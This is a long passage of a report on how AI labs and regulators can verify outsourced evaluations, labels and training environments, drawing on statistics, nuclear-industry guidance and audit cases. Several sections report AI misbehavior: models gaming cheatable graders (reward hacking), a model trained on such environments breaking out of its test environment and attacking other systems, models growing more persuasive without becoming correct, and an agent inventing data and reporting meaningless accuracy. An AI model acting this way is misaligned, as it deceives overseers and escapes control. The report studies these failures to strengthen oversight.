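3. Guess the true labels again, giving more weight to workers with fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Patterns of agreement make this possible. Take three workers, of whom Ana is right 95% of the time and Ben and Carl 60%, and assume that they err independently and equally often in both directions. Ana agrees with each of the others on 59% of replies, while Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 52%. For any two workers, twice their agreement minus one equals the product of (2 × accuracy − 1) for each. The lab can therefore calculate Ana's accuracy from the three agreement rates:

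(2A − 1)² = (0.18 × 0.18) / 0.04 = 0.81, so A = 95%

Suppose Ana labels 95% of replies correctly, two other workers each label 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. If Ana calls a reply safe and the other two call it unsafe, weighting the workers by their reliability gives Ana's label. When safe and unsafe replies are equally common, the odds are about 8 to 1 that she is right (19 × (0.4/0.6)²). Majority voting would label 82% of such a batch correctly, and weighting by reliability would raise that to 95%.

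The full method also estimates separate error rates for each type of answer, which helps if a worker misses unsafe replies more often than they raise false alarms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with three labels per item and errors of that kind, in which Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels and majority voting recovered 79.4%. Two of the 12 simulated workers were deliberately bad, and without them the advantage shrank to about three percentage points. Few projects use such methods. A 2023 survey by Klie and colleagues found only three datasets that reported doing so.

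Dawid-Skene assumes that workers' mistakes are independent given the true answer (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024). If Ben and Carl have both misread the rule on sarcastic threats, which make up a fifth of the replies, they will agree with each other every time, and Ana, who has read it correctly, will differ from them on 20% of replies. The method, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes as a "popularity contest for labels", will then estimate that Ben and Carl are perfect and that Ana has a 20% error rate.

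AI judges on a panel often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel matched that view 72% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. By Kohli's measure, the nine were worth about two independent votes. Dawid-Skene and similar weighting schemes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

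*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that an error common to all judges can't be identified from their scores or disagreements without an outside reference or further assumptions. Asking the judges about opposite statements can expose some shared errors. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", each must be wrong about one of them. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that models that confidently get both statements wrong pass this test. Gold items written by someone who knows the answer are still the best outside reference, but they work only if they include cases like the sarcastic threats.

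### Work with no single right answer

Some labels record people's preferences, so people can disagree without anyone being wrong. If 60 of 100 people prefer the shorter of two replies and 40 prefer the longer, a majority vote would record only "shorter", and the model would learn that everyone prefers short replies. The lab could instead keep the 60–40 split and look at who chose each reply. Perhaps the 40 were beginners who needed the extra explanation, in which case the model should learn to ask users how much they already know.

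Disagreement can also come from carelessness, which the lab can distinguish from real differences of opinion by asking the same raters again a week later. Suppose any two raters agree on 65% of pairs. If each rater repeats their earlier choice 95% of the time, the differences between raters are mostly real. If they repeat it only 66% of the time, they are probably guessing or don't care. Gold items can still catch inattention if one of the two replies has an obvious defect, such as being in the wrong language. For subjective work, Tseng and colleagues suggest having raters work without conferring, then explain their choices in a discussion afterward.

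Evaluators' reasons matter even when their scores match. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who gave an answer the same score did so for different reasons. Some thought it was out of date, others that it was incomplete or off topic. A lab that saw only the score wouldn't know which of these problems to fix.

Raters may also prefer an answer because it sounds right. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained on human feedback, giving people only a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about long passages and 18% for programs. Those models are now old, and reviewers with more time might have done better. But the problem lay partly with the people, and the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* also took longer and more formal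 answers to be more complete and reliable. If a lab's raters have this habit, the model will learn to be wordy and overconfident even if every label is an honest preference.

For an expert essay, the lab can have one specialist check the citations and calculations and another assess the argument without knowing who wrote the essay. The lab can also test its reviewers by having a specialist plant serious errors in polished essays. If the reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, they miss about 40%. If they then report serious errors in 6% of the vendor's essays, the true figure is probably nearer 10%.

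The rules for grading essays need the same treatment, and an AI judge isn't yet a good substitute for a person for this. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted one of eight kinds of fault in 480 sets of grading rules and left 60 intact. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly named the fault, or recognized that there was none, in 56.7% of cases.

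### Training environments and automatic graders

Labs increasingly buy *training environments* instead of finished labels. An environment is software in which a model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug or filing an expense report. An automatic grader scores each attempt, so one faulty grader can produce thousands of bad labels. Training then makes the high-scoring behavior more likely.

Barber and Denain spoke to 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI and found that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each. They also cite an estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing to train on each task, so a broken task can waste more than its price. Above all, the people they spoke to wanted to be sure that a high score meant the model had really done the task. Several said that quality control limited production more than finding experts did.

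An engineer checks for undeserved passes by reading some of the successful attempts. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 attempts that had passed their tests, taken from a public dataset used to train a coding agent. In 19.4%, the model's code behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, but one AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and at least one of two AI reviewers judged 10.5% to be wrong. No person checked those verdicts. Rajan also had a model write new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. A lab that lets AI repair its graders should at least run every new test against a known solution.

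Tasks that the model never solves need checking as well, because they may be impossible. Buyers often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. That rule will discard some sound tasks, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 27% chance of failing 64 times in a row. A *blind solve*, in which a person who hasn't seen the answer completes the task, is better evidence that the task is possible. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using AI judges to check whether unsolved tasks were truly hard or had unclear instructions, a broken environment or a faulty grader. Other AI judges looked for successes that exploited gaps in the tests.

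When a model fails a task, the answer key and tests need the same audit as those of a purchased evaluation, because only a real mistake by the model is a reason to train it differently. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) adds that automatic graders can reject a correct answer written in an equivalent mathematical form.

The surrounding software can also fail. Auriel W, who has worked on this kind of training for Google's Gemini, describes a simulated sales database that returns old records after the model has updated them. The model acts sensibly on the wrong information, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W's rule of thumb is to fix the environment before blaming the model if such faults cause more than 5% of attempts to fail.

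An average score won't reveal these faults, because a model that has learned to exploit its grader scores higher. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports small simulations in which the share of answers the grader accepted kept rising while the share that were correct eventually fell. Auditing more of the wrongly accepted answers reduced the problem.

Even Anthropic, a leading lab, was producing environments faster than it could vet them in spring 2026, so in April it froze all changes to those in production for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for broken tasks, misconfiguration or graders that a model could cheat, and returned them to production only after they had been fixed and recertified. Anthropic doesn't say how many it had bought and how many its own staff had built, so the figure isn't an error rate for vendors, but it does show that a buyer can't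 assume its in-house environments are sound.

The consequences may go beyond wasted computing. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with graders that could be cheated. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems more than it had before that training. Production training mixes in far fewer such environments, so this was closer to a worst case. Qi, Wright and colleagues, who ran the experiment, want labs to put much more effort into attacking their own environments and monitoring training transcripts.

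Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and wants the people responsible for each environment to help make the monitors more precise. When a lab buys an environment, nobody there may be responsible for it unless a manager appoints someone. The lab can also audit dismissals as it would a batch of labels. If a second engineer rechecks 59 randomly chosen dismissals and agrees with every one, the lab can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all dismissals were mistaken, assuming the engineer can recognize a broken environment.

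## Deciding which skills to keep in-house and how many people they take

Few labs can employ an expert in every outsourced service they have to check. Nuclear operators have a similar problem. They buy reactor designs, safety analyses and maintenance from contractors, but their licenses make them responsible for the safety of the whole site. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has therefore written down what operators must still be able to do themselves.

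### What a nuclear operator has to keep

Under ONR's guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), an operator is an intelligent customer if it can recognize when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, and review and accept the result. The operator must also understand its *safety case*, the written argument that the plant is safe, and be able to lead its presentation to the regulator. If contractors prepare the safety case, the operator must confirm that they are qualified and used a suitable method and the right data. It must also know the limits of their analysis and be able to challenge it. ONR does not expect the operator to know enough to do the detailed analysis itself.

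An operator's *core safety capability* is the people and knowledge it needs to stay in control of safety. To identify them, the operator lists every post that can affect nuclear safety and marks those with an intelligent-customer role. It has to justify the size of this group, look for posts that would be hard to refill, and plan for succession. Oversight can be lighter where the risk is lower. ONR treats the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and thinks its members should be trained for that role.

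Operators also need to explain in a written *make-or-buy policy* which work they do themselves and which they contract out. Cost can influence the choice but cannot override safety. Before relying on a contractor, the operator considers how scarce the contractor's skill is, how much site knowledge the job takes, and how easily it could replace the contractor. If essential work depends on one specialist, the operator has to justify this and say what it would do if the contract ended.

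ONR prefers direct employees for the core group but accepts *embedded contractors*, who complete the operator's training and competence checks and work under its rules. The company that designed the reactor cannot be part of the core, however long it stays involved. *The Intelligent Customer*, by Jones, who works for Canada's nuclear regulator, applies the same rule to contractor organizations there.

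People also leave and take knowledge with them. *Intelligent customer capability* (2026), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats "corporate memory" as key to being an intelligent customer. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a formal handover whenever someone in an intelligent customer role leaves it.

ONR points to accidents in which decisions about contractors played a direct part, including the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. It does not compare operators that kept more expertise with those that kept less, so its guidance rests more on professional judgment than on measurement. The guidance fits the research on absorptive capacity and is more specific than that research about what to do.

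### What an AI lab would write down

A lab that wanted to meet this standard would start with its own safety case or risk report and mark every claim that depends on purchased work. It would then need to record:

- the decision that each evaluation, red-team exercise or labeling project informs, and the employee who accepts the work
- the skills that employee needs, evidence that they have them, and the name of a trained deputy
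- the make-or-buy policy, and how it applied to each contract
- what the lab will do if a vendor closes, has a serious incident or sells a large stake to a competitor
- a signed acceptance of each delivery, with the faults found and how the vendor fixed them

A vendor may know more than the lab and offer to draft the specification. ONR's *Procurement and Intelligent Customer Capability* (2024), a guide on security, allows this if the buyer's own qualified staff review the draft before anyone signs the contract.

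Labs could include much of this material in the safety frameworks they already publish. A template from METR (2025) has headings for qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources, where a lab could also describe the people who accept outsourced work.

A contract engineer who works inside the lab for a year, under its rules, could count toward its core capability. A lab should not count outside assessors like those now embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic, who are useful because they don't take on the lab's habits or answer to its managers. If a lab relied on them to catch its vendors' mistakes, it would have nobody to judge the assessors' work.

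### Choosing what to make and what to buy

The nuclear guidance gives little help in deciding whether a particular AI evaluation belongs in-house. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest a way to decide in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford memo aimed mainly at governments. They first ask who has the expertise, money, classified information and model access the evaluation requires. From that group, they choose whoever is likely to work fastest and is independent enough for the size of the risk. If a capable developer has an interest in the result, they also ask whether a public body could detect that the evaluation didn't work, and how long that would take.

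Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to biological weapons. They say government institutes should build any test that uses classified information and needs deep access to the model. For studies of whether a model helps people use unclassified information, they say governments should fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

A lab usually has the most access and often the most skill, but it also has the strongest interest in a good result. So it makes sense for the lab to build the tests that guide its own development and buy the ones meant to reassure other people. For any evaluation it buys, it can ask a version of the Oxford question, which is whether anyone on staff would notice before the release if the evaluation didn't work. If no one would, the lab should hire someone who would notice, and should do so before signing the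 contract.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, is more specific about qualifications. Labs that sign it agree that their evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable evidence of this expertise includes a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published and widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. Teams should also get enough time (at least 20 business days for most evaluations) and engineering support to find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

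These terms are weaker for purchased work. The Code's appendix on outside evaluators requires them to be qualified too, but sets no qualifications for the lab employee who receives their report. A lab may also accept outside evaluators' assurance that they have enough staff. ONR is stricter and expects an operator to have auditable evidence that a contractor's staff are as well qualified as the operator's own would be. A lab could meet that standard by asking for the names and recent work of the people assigned to its test.

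### Three levels of skill

HSE, like ONR, accepts that a buyer may be unable to do the detailed work. Human Factors 101's *The "Intelligent Customer"*, an article on high-hazard industries, proposes a harder test: "Could you do the work yourself if the contractor was to disappear?" It also asks when the buyer last did so. Both views can be right, because some purchases need much more skill than others. It helps to distinguish three levels:

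- **Reading.** Staff can read a report critically, see what is missing from it and tell whether the conclusion follows.
- **Re-performing.** Staff can also repeat part of the work, such as relabeling a sample or rerunning some of the tasks, and explain any difference.
- **Building.** Staff can produce a substitute good enough to base a decision on if the vendor fails. It can be smaller than the original.

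Reading the vendor's report may be enough if a mistake would do little harm or if other people will probably catch it. A lab should be able to re-perform the work if a mistake could be serious and the report wouldn't reveal it. It needs builders if it also couldn't replace the vendor in time. For a large lab, these rules give roughly the following results.

| Outsourced work | Harm if it is wrong | Ease of checking | Ease of replacing the vendor | Skill to keep |
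|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark score used in marketing | Low | Easy, since others can rerun it | Easy | Reading |
| Ratings of tone and style | Moderate, since they shape training | Only by relabeling | Easy | Re-performing |
| Labels for a safety filter | High | Only by relabeling, with knowledge of the policy | Moderate | Re-performing |
| Training environments | High | Hard, because a cheated grader gives high scores | Moderate | Re-performing |
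| Red-teaming | High | Easy for reported failures, hard for missed ones | Moderate | Re-performing |
| Cyber evaluation before release | High | Hard | Hard, with few firms available | Building |
| Biological-weapons evaluation | Very high | Hard, and some facts are classified | Hard | Re-performing, with government builders |
| Independent review of a risk report | High | Moderate, if the evidence is available | Hard | Reading |

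The last two rows are exceptions to the rules because a lab can't build a test from secrets it isn't allowed to see, and a lab-written substitute for an independent review would not be independent. A smaller company that only adapts another firm's model could drop a level in several rows, but it would still need someone who can read the reports.

### How many people the checks take

The estimates below are illustrative, and a lab should replace the inputs with its own. Suppose 40 batches of labels arrive each month and reviewers check 200 items in each, at ten minutes an item. That takes:

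40 × 200 × 10 / 60 ≈ 1,333 hours a month

If a full-time employee has 140 productive hours a month after leave, meetings and training, the work needs nine to ten people. The number depends heavily on sample size and item difficulty.

| Items checked in each batch | 3 minutes an item | 10 minutes an item | 30 minutes an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.8 people | 2.8 people | 8.4 people |
| 200 | 2.9 people | 9.5 people | 28.6 people |
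| 400 | 5.7 people | 19.0 people | 57.1 people |

Doubling the sample from 200 to 400 doubles the staff needed, but for a batch with 8% errors it narrows the margin of error only from 3.8 percentage points to 2.7. The lab would do better to save large samples for the labels that matter most. If ten of the 40 batches concern safety and get 200 checks each, and the other 30 get 59 each, the work takes about 628 hours, or four to five people. But the lab will wrongly reject more of the 30 routine batches, because each passes only if its sample of 59 has no errors.

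Most of these reviewers don't have to be permanent employees. The lab can hire people by the hour to relabel items and check their accuracy with its own gold items. But it needs its own specialists to settle disagreements. With a fairly inaccurate reviewer, about 50 items in each sample of 200 will need a specialist's decision. At ten minutes per item and 40 batches a month, that is 333 hours of work, enough for two to three specialists. Someone also has to be responsible for the labeling guidelines. A lab would therefore need perhaps four core employees to run the whole operation.

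For one outside cyber evaluation, a lab might budget as follows.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Agree on the question, model version and access | 30 |
| Test the environment and the emergency stop | 16 |
| Help to monitor the runs | 20 |
| Audit 30 tasks and their answer keys, an hour each | 30 |
| Read 50 transcripts, half an hour each | 25 |
| Rerun a sample of the tasks | 40 |
| Try to get a better performance on failed tasks | 24 |
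| Check the conclusions and brief whoever decides | 15 |
| **Total** | **200** |

The total is about 1.4 people working for a month. Without the audit, the rerun and the attempt to improve the model's performance, it would be 106 hours. That reduction is roughly the difference between re-performing the work and only reading it. If the transcripts were long enough to take two hours each, reading them would take 100 hours instead of 25.

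Twelve such evaluations a year would need only 1.4 people if they were evenly spaced. But if four arrive in the month before a release, the lab needs 800 hours of work that month, or nearly six people. A lab that staffs for the average will be short of reviewers when the results matter most. It could borrow engineers from other teams if they have practiced the checks beforehand, or spread the evaluations over the model's development.

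The range of skills needed also sets a minimum team size. The evaluation above needs a network engineer, a security expert, someone who builds evaluations and someone who understands statistics. If each skill needs a lead and a deputy, and each person can cover two skills, the team needs at least four people, even when there is little work.

### AI models as checkers

AI models are the cheapest substitute for staff. They can read far more than people can, as Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts showed, and they sometimes check things people don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of published papers noted that the models had opened the underlying code and found faults in it, which one scientist said a human reviewer would not have done.

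In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models audit 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had already reviewed. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 separate issues. The best model exactly identified 13 of the 24, and the five together identified 20, for less than $15. All five also found that one task's official solution silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not flagged. But the models produced 383 findings, including duplicates, and Tu and colleagues say that experts still have to review them.

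Omissions seem to be harder for models to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as removing a statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. This is a serious gap for a buyer, because some of the worst failures in outsourced AI work involved things nobody had mentioned, like the feedback platforms missing from Anthropic's February risk report. Litvak did not give the same papers to human reviewers, so people might have missed the deletions too.

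Models also struggle with unwritten conventions. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude reviewed a function that estimated interest rates with a method practitioners consider wrong. In all five reviews, Claude raised an irrelevant point about sorting and declared the method correct. Someone who worked with interest rates could have spotted the mistake or put the convention in the specification.

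False alarms are another problem. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, asked two models to find rule violations in records of AI agents' actions. The model that was better at finding both violations in records with two also reported problems in 98 of 100 records with none. A lab that relied on it would have to recheck nearly every record. False alarms can still be useful. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports that AI reviewers wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes to scientific software, but most of their objections were about real weaknesses.

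Models released since most of these tests probably catch more. But a panel of them may not be much more reliable, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. When all nine of Kohli's AI judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of that quality would almost never all have been wrong together. Panels of people were worth four to six independent votes, compared with about two for the models.

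Kohli also cites a proof that an AI judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, whatever statistical correction is used. If that limit applied to the example of 40 batches, the lab would still need about five of its nine or ten reviewers.

Reviewers should not see a vendor's labels or a model's answers before making their own judgments. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that seeing a wrong model answer can make reviewers less accurate.

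### Second vendors and shared experts

A second vendor protects the lab if the first one fails, and comparing their work can reveal mistakes. But if the lab's own guidelines contain a mistake, both vendors will repeat it.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish between asking someone whether an existing label is right and asking for a new one. When the bias favors the existing label, a new label can add information that more reviews may not. A lab should therefore have the second vendor label a sample without seeing the first vendor's answers. It still needs an employee to decide which vendor is right when they disagree.

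Several buyers could also share experts whom none of them needs full time. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that countries could pool research on evaluations, and that institutes in countries with leading labs might run the most critical tests for others. There is little evidence yet of how well such sharing would work. The savings could be large for rare skills. If three labs each need a biosecurity reviewer for three months a year, one person could in principle serve them all.

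Labs that share a reviewer may need that person at the same time. If each lab's busy months fall at random, at least two labs will want the reviewer at once in about 16% of months. Competitors often release models close together, so the real figure would probably be higher. ONR has a similar worry about staff on loan from a parent company, and wants a guarantee that they can't all be called back at once. A lab would need the same guarantee from a pool, along with rules on confidentiality.

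A mistake by shared experts can also affect several labs. ONR's security guide warns that a supplier of niche products may serve several nuclear sites, so poor work by one firm can affect them all. Irregular's clients had this problem in 2026. A pool also can't give a lab corporate memory, since a visiting expert won't know why the lab made earlier changes to its safeguards. Pooling therefore works best for specialist advice, when each lab has an employee who knows what to ask and how to use the answer.

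### Testing the team with planted defects

A lab can test its checkers by hiding known faults in the work they receive. For a team that reviews evaluations, these could include a wrong answer key, a tool crash scored as a failure, or a conclusion that goes beyond the results. Someone outside the team should plant the faults and remove them before anyone relies on the work.

If the team catches 14 of 20 planted defects, its catch rate is 70%, but with so few defects the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. A team that catches only half of defects on average would still catch 14 or more about 6% of the time. Measuring a rate near 70% to within ten percentage points takes about 80 defects, which a lab could reach in a year by planting 20 each quarter. Published tests can be just as small. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an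 AI auditor caught 10 of 12 planted defects, with an interval from 55% to 95%.

The defects should be spread over many deliveries, because a reviewer who skims one report may miss every fault in it. Twenty faults in two reports are therefore not twenty separate tests. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI code reviewers on only eight cases and had two results that looked statistically significant. Neither remained so once he treated each case, instead of each finding, as the unit of evidence.

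The test should also include sound work with no planted faults, to show how often the team raises false alarms. Suppose 10% of deliveries have a serious fault and the team catches 70% of those. In 100 deliveries, it will raise seven correct alarms. If it also objects to half of the 90 sound deliveries, it will raise 45 false alarms, and people will soon ignore it. If it objects to only one in ten, it will raise nine false alarms, and almost half of its alarms will be right.

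Useful planted defects are hard to write. Litvak's first defects were so obvious that the models caught nearly all of them, and he had to make them subtler, partly by deleting text. Xue's original answer key listed one fault in records that contained two, so a checker was penalized for a correct finding. A second expert should therefore review the planted defects before the test, and the team should be able to appeal its score.

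The buyer has to get faults fixed as well as catch them, so the lab can also ask the team to write the instruction it would send the vendor, then have a specialist judge whether it would fix the problem. If the team is expected to be able to build a substitute, the test is a drill in which the vendor is unavailable for two weeks and a release decision is due.

Between tests, a manager can look for warning signs:

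- **The team never rejects anything.** If 5% of batches are bad and reviewers catch 70% of those, three months without a rejection among 40 batches a month would happen only about 1.4% of the time. A year without rejecting any of 12 evaluations would be unremarkable, at 65%.
- **One person holds a skill.** Work stops, or goes through unchecked, when that person is away.
- **The vendor explains the results to the board** because nobody at the lab can.
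- **Nobody can say why the lab chose this vendor or how it arrived at the specification.** ONR's inspectors ask operators both questions.
- **The vendor settles every disagreement,** or staff approve work faster than they could have read it.

### Pay, turnover and practice

Pay affects which skills a lab should keep in-house. Suppose a specialist costs $400 an hour as a consultant, or $420,000 a year as an employee, including benefits. The employee is cheaper if the lab needs more than 1,050 hours a year, which is a little over 60% of their productive time. Even below that, the lab may want an employee for work that depends on knowing its models and past decisions. The lab also has to pay its checkers enough to keep them from moving to the vendors or to the team that builds the models.

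Some staff will leave anyway. If 20% of a ten-person team leaves each year and each replacement takes six months to become useful, the lab loses a person-year of work annually. If only one employee has a particular skill, the lab has a 20% chance of losing it within the year. A second person with the skill reduces that chance to 4% if their decisions to leave are unrelated, but they may not be, since a vendor that hires one may well hire the other. Good handover notes help, especially if they record why the team rejected a batch or accepted a doubtful result.

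People who stay need time for hands-on work to keep their skills current. One day a week of it would cut each person's checking time from 140 hours a month to 112. The 40 batches would then take about twelve people instead of nine or ten.

Staff may not keep those skills if an AI agent does the hands-on work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals had half an hour to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a company, with an AI agent to help. The data didn't record who had left, so without intervention the agent invented that information from the same figures it then used to make its predictions, and reported high but meaningless accuracy. Eleven of the 20 submissions had this flaw. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task, but they were more likely to submit invalid work and understood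 it less well. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent, and tended to finish less.

The study was small and lasted one session, so it can't show how skills fade over months. But it suggests that a manager who rewards checkers for the number of reviews they finish will favor the wrong people. A better measure is whether they can still do the work. To test this, each checker could rebuild a small part of a purchased evaluation every few months, partly without AI help, and compare the result with the vendor's. If nobody on the team has done this in the past year, the lab should assume that its staff can only read such evaluations, and should hire or retrain before buying another that requires more than reading.

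## How regulators oversee testers they do not employ

A lab that doubts a vendor's result can rerun the test because it owns the model, but a regulator has to ask the developer for the model and may not have chosen the tester. How much skill the regulator needs depends largely on who picks the tester and who pays.

### Hiring, licensing and reading

When a regulator hires testers, its staff have the same tasks as staff at a lab that hires them. The regulator also needs the legal power to make the developer supply the right version of the model, and an engineer who can confirm that the developer has done so.

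Licensing leaves most decisions about testing to private firms. The government decides which firms may verify developers, and each developer chooses and pays a licensed firm. The regulator no longer writes test plans, but when a firm applies for a license, it has to judge whether the firm's plan is sound or merely persuasive. It also has to notice if a licensed firm's work gets worse, and prove this well enough to revoke the license. Applications are written before that work is done, so the regulator's staff have to examine finished audits.

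Under the lightest arrangement, developers report on their own safety, with or without help from outsiders they commission. The regulator then needs both staff who can spot what a report omits and the authority to demand the evidence behind it. Reading a report closely reveals only some problems. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's February survey by looking closely at the answer choices, but it lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring in August because of examples missing from the public report.

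### What happened in aviation, medical devices and accounting

Boeing came close to being the only entity deciding whether the 737 MAX could fly. A 2026 Fortune article arguing for independent AI verification nevertheless uses Boeing as a model, on the grounds that if the company found a structural problem during testing, it "wouldn't be the only entity deciding" whether the plane could fly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes some of Boeing's employees to approve work on its behalf. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to that unit.

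FAA staff had a poor understanding of MCAS, software that pushed the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down when a single sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development without updating the safety assessment it had given the FAA. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency.

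The FAA needed more engineers who understood flight controls and how pilots react to them in order to ask what a changed system might do. It also failed to use some of the expertise it had. After the first crash, its analysts calculated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

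Most AI proposals would use outside firms rather than the developer's own employees, so European medical devices are a closer comparison. Private companies called *notified bodies* certify these devices, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. Roughly 300,000 women in 65 countries received PIP implants.

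French inspectors found the unapproved silicone in 2010, after surgeons had reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. The skills needed to detect it were ordinary. An accountant could have compared PIP's purchases of approved silicone with its implant sales, and a chemist could have tested an implant taken from a hospital shelf. TÜV presumably could have found both experts, but nobody required it to use them. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they did have to act on signs of trouble. EU rules now require surprise visits.

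American financial audit has the same conflict of interest, because companies pay their own auditors, but a regulator rechecks the work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal. Its inspectors, many of them former auditors, review selected parts of finished audits. In 2023, 46% of the audits they reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024, the share fell to 39% overall, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest American firms.

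These rates don't mean that the companies' accounts were wrong that often. The PCAOB also picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Even so, the inspectors found serious faults in the work of an old profession with detailed standards and qualifying exams. If verifiers of AI developers did no better than the auditors in 2024, about two in five assessments would reach a conclusion the evidence didn't support.

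Even skilled inspectors are less effective if the firms they inspect learn what will be checked. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which let it improve the paperwork beforehand. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty. A labeling vendor gains the same advantage if it learns which items are gold. An AI regulator would have to keep its choice of tests secret from verifiers who may later hire its staff.

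The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million for 2025. It oversees the audits of thousands of companies, so an AI regulator could manage with far less, but like the PCAOB, it would need people who have done the work they are judging.

### What public AI bodies can do now

Britain's AISI comes closest to having such people. In 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. Because it already builds and runs its own tests, it could repeat a private verifier's work in several fields. Its incident in the summer of 2026 shows that even a well-staffed public body needs someone else to check its setups.

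The European Union's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but they cover all of AI policy, including support for industry. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models, and the law lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help covering weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and other risks to society, as well as software for testing AI agents. Like any other buyer, the AI Office therefore needs someone in each of these fields who can judge whether a contractor's test is good.

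The American center has the least money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

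CAISSI's independence is in doubt too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that displease the industry, while others think the move might bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but as long as CAISSI doesn't publish, outsiders can't check whether its conclusions match its evidence.

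The center has already relied on a company to build a test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it under a joint research agreement with the center. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. Scale then tested about 30 models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often answered a question even after identifying it as potentially dangerous.

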